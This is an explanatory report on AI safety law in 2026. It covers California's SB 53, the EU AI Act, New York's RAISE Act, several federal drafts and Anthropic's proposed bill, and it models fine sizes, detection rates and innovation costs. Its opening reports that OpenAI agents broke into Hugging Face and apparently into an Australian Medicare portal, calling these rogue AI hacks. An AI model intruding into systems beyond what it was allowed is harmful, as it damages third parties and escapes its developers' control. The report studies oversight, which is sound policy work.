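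When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed a stronger bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably would not have met the threshold either. OpenAI reported that breach 29 days after recording it, almost twice the time California allows.

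By December 2026 there was little enforcement to learn from. In California's best-known case, the state decided that nobody had to report anything, and the state's first public summary of incident reports was not due until January 2027. New York's law had not taken effect. The European Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It was too early to say whether any of these laws had made a developer more careful.

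### Proposals for stronger American rules

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Senate negotiators then considered a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could also block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in federal court, and that the bill would override state laws. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants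 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty resembles negligence, except that a regulator could enforce it before anyone was hurt. Like negligence, it might not steer the developer towards the safe product.

In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released a separate framework for catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

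Later that month, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have independent evaluators examine the developer and its models. The evaluators would be registered with the Commerce Department but might be paid by the developer. If they found a catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would have to persuade a federal judge to block the release. The judge could block it only if the model might cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

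TechSpot mocked the threshold for blocking a model, saying it implied that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would be acceptable. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible, and the wording resembles the definition already in California law. The threshold would not make smaller harms legal. Developers would still be liable for them, and a company as rich as Anthropic could easily pay for $999 million of damage. The weakness is that the same threshold would apply to a start-up that could not pay that much.

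The probability of disaster that the judge requires may matter more than the dollar figure. Many advanced models could conceivably contribute to $1 billion of damage, so a judge who required only a remote possibility would have grounds to block most of them. A judge who required proof that disaster was likely would not block the product in the trillion-dollar example, because its chance of disaster is only 1%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* notes another limit, that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. That would spare developers conflicting orders, but nobody else could act if the department hesitated.

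Congress had stronger options by early December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stricter state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its provisions would apply only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given the pace of AI progress.

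California legislators introduced further bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and the more aggressive SB 27. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and could cap how fast their models improve.

The table compares the main regimes. Its last column assumes that the developer in the trillion-dollar example is subject to each one.

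| Regime | What it requires | Who checks | What happens on breach | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Test models and reduce systemic risks | The Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal | Could be large if its revenue is high |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents | State emergency office and attorney general | Fine of up to $1m per violation | Very small, and none if the plan omits the measure |
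| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster reports | New state office and attorney general | Fine of up to $1m, then $3m | Very small, for the same reasons |
| China's chatbot rules (in force) | Pass a security assessment before public launch | Internet regulator | Service cannot launch or must stop | Small, because tests focus on content |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes | Not settled | Government can block release | Probably buys the measure, but may still build the risky product |
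| Anthropic's draft | Undergo independent evaluations | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Judge can block release | Depends on the probability of disaster the judge requires |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo evaluations, without binding federal standards | Independent verifiers | Government can block release | Depends on when officials use that power |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | Independent verifiers and the regulator | No release | Cannot sell the careless version if the tests work |
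| SAFE AI Act | Meet government standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block release; liability for some harms | Could favour the safe product if liability is strict |

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose the government does require the $2 billion measure on the risky product, and courts apply strict liability. The developer expects to gain $7 billion if it breaks the rule and $5.8 billion if it builds the safe product, which is its best legal option. If p is the chance that the government catches and fines it, and F is the fine, the developer obeys only when

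p × F > $1.2 billion

The next table shows how many maximum fines would add up to that amount if the government caught every violation. The earlier New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| Law | Maximum fine | Fines needed to exceed $1.2bn |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | 1,201 |
| California, before the cut | $10m | 121 |
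| New York RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m | 401 |
| New York, before the amendment | $10m, then $30m | 41 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | One, if revenue is above $40bn |

The state fines are far too small to change the decision by themselves, and would be even without the cuts. A prosecutor might count several violations in one release, but is unlikely to count hundreds. A $1 million fine could cost a developer more than $1 million if customers left or victims used the finding in court, but the deterrent would then be reputational damage or liability rather than the fine itself.

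The European fine is the right size for the largest companies. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That would outweigh the $1.2 billion if Anthropic saw at least a 60% chance of paying the maximum. A developer with $1 billion of revenue could cause just as much harm but would face a maximum fine of only $30 million.

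The developer with $100 billion could afford a fine large enough to deter it. A 10% chance of a $13 billion fine, for example, would make it obey. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation if lawmakers allow fines that are large compared with the profit from breaking the rules.

The power to block a release works differently, because it can prevent harm without deterring anyone. Suppose the developer submits the risky product without the measure. If the regulator catches it, the developer adds the measure, releases the product and expects to gain $5.5 billion, only $0.3 billion less than from the safe product. If the regulator misses the problem, the developer gains $1.2 billion more than from the safe product. Submitting the risky product is therefore worthwhile for the developer unless the regulator catches more than 80% of such attempts.

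At a detection rate of 70%, the developer would submit a product without the required safeguards, and society's expected gain would be only $0.1 billion, compared with $5.8 billion from the safe product. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding a fine for such attempts. If the regulator caught half of them, a fine of a little over $0.9 billion would be enough. A power to block models therefore needs either very good tests or a substantial penalty for failing them.

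### The cost to innovation and small companies

Standards also impose costs on developers that would have behaved well without them. In the example, society gains $7.8 billion when a developer releases the safe product instead of the careless one. If one developer in ten would otherwise have released the careless product, a standard that prevented this would be worthwhile as long as compliance cost less than $780 million per developer on average. The limit falls in proportion to that share, so at one in a hundred it would be $78 million.

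Disclosure laws probably cost much less than either figure. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Approval requirements could cost much more if they delayed useful products for months, and nobody has yet measured what they would cost for advanced AI. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation and outside checks helped innovation in aviation software by reducing uncertainty about liability. This is plausible for an industry whose customers fear crashes, but they do not estimate how much innovation there would have been without the rules.

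Evidence from other fields shows that regulation can drive out existing products and discourage new ones. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that the European privacy law that took effect in 2018 led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worth little or have misused people's data, and a privacy law that covers millions of small products is a poor guide to a safety law for a handful of companies. The study is better evidence of what might happen if lawmakers applied the same safety duties to every AI start-up.

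Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting small companies. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, reports that critics of the Illinois law still said it would harm innovation and "pick winners". Exemptions can also discourage growth. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules that begin when a company has 50 employees. They found that companies just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate, and estimated from a model fitted to the data that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5.7%. A threshold of $500 million in revenue probably has less effect, because few companies would give up that much growth to avoid publishing a safety plan.

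The more serious problem with exempting small developers is that they are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. In California and New York, a smaller company that trains a sufficiently large model still has to report critical incidents, but the fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that the state may then need another law. A threshold based on what a model can do would exempt only start-ups whose models are harmless, although someone would have to test a company's models to determine whether it was exempt.

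### Losing ground to foreign developers

One objection to mandatory safety standards is that a country that regulates its own developers might lose business to foreign ones without becoming any safer. The strength of this objection depends on how likely the standards are to cause a foreign company to release a dangerous product it would not otherwise have released.

Call that chance r. Without the rule, the home developer releases the risky product without the measure, and its country expects to lose $2 billion. With the rule, it builds the safe product and the country gains $5.8 billion, unless a foreign company steps in with the careless product. In the worst case, the foreign company takes all the sales and all of the $10 billion of expected harm falls on the home country. The rule is then worthwhile if

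5.8(1 − r) − 10r > −2

which means that r must be below about 49%. If the home developer can still sell the safe product, the limit rises to 78%. A foreign product that would have appeared anyway is not a reason to drop the rule, because the home country is still better off with one dangerous product than with two.

A developer cannot escape a law that applies to everyone who sells in a market just by moving its offices. The EU's duties bind American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, and New York's law covers models that operate in the state wherever the developer is based. These laws offer much less protection against a foreign model that anyone can download, because a criminal can use it even if the developer does no business in the victim's country.

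Falling behind could also cause harms that the example leaves out. A government might worry that its hospitals would lack the best tools for finding flaws in their own software, or that a rival's armed forces would gain an advantage. These concerns are stronger objections to rules that slow every model, such as caps on the pace of progress, than to requiring a particular safeguard. A safeguard that costs money but takes little time need not give a foreign competitor much of a lead.

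An international agreement could reduce the problem by making rivals accept similar rules. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to promote it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact could lower r only if the countries where dangerous models might be built joined it and turned its principles into rules with penalties.
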